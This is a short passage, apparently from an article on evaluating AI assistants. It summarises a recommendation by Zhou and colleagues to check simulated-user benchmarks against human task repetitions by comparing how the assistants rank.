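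Zhou and colleagues recommend a more direct check. A developer can use simulated users to compare many assistants, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and see whether the assistants rank in the same order. A simulator that gets the order right is good enough for choosing between assistants, even if judges immediately recognise it as a simulator. It may still be wrong about how often the chosen assistant will succeed with real customers.
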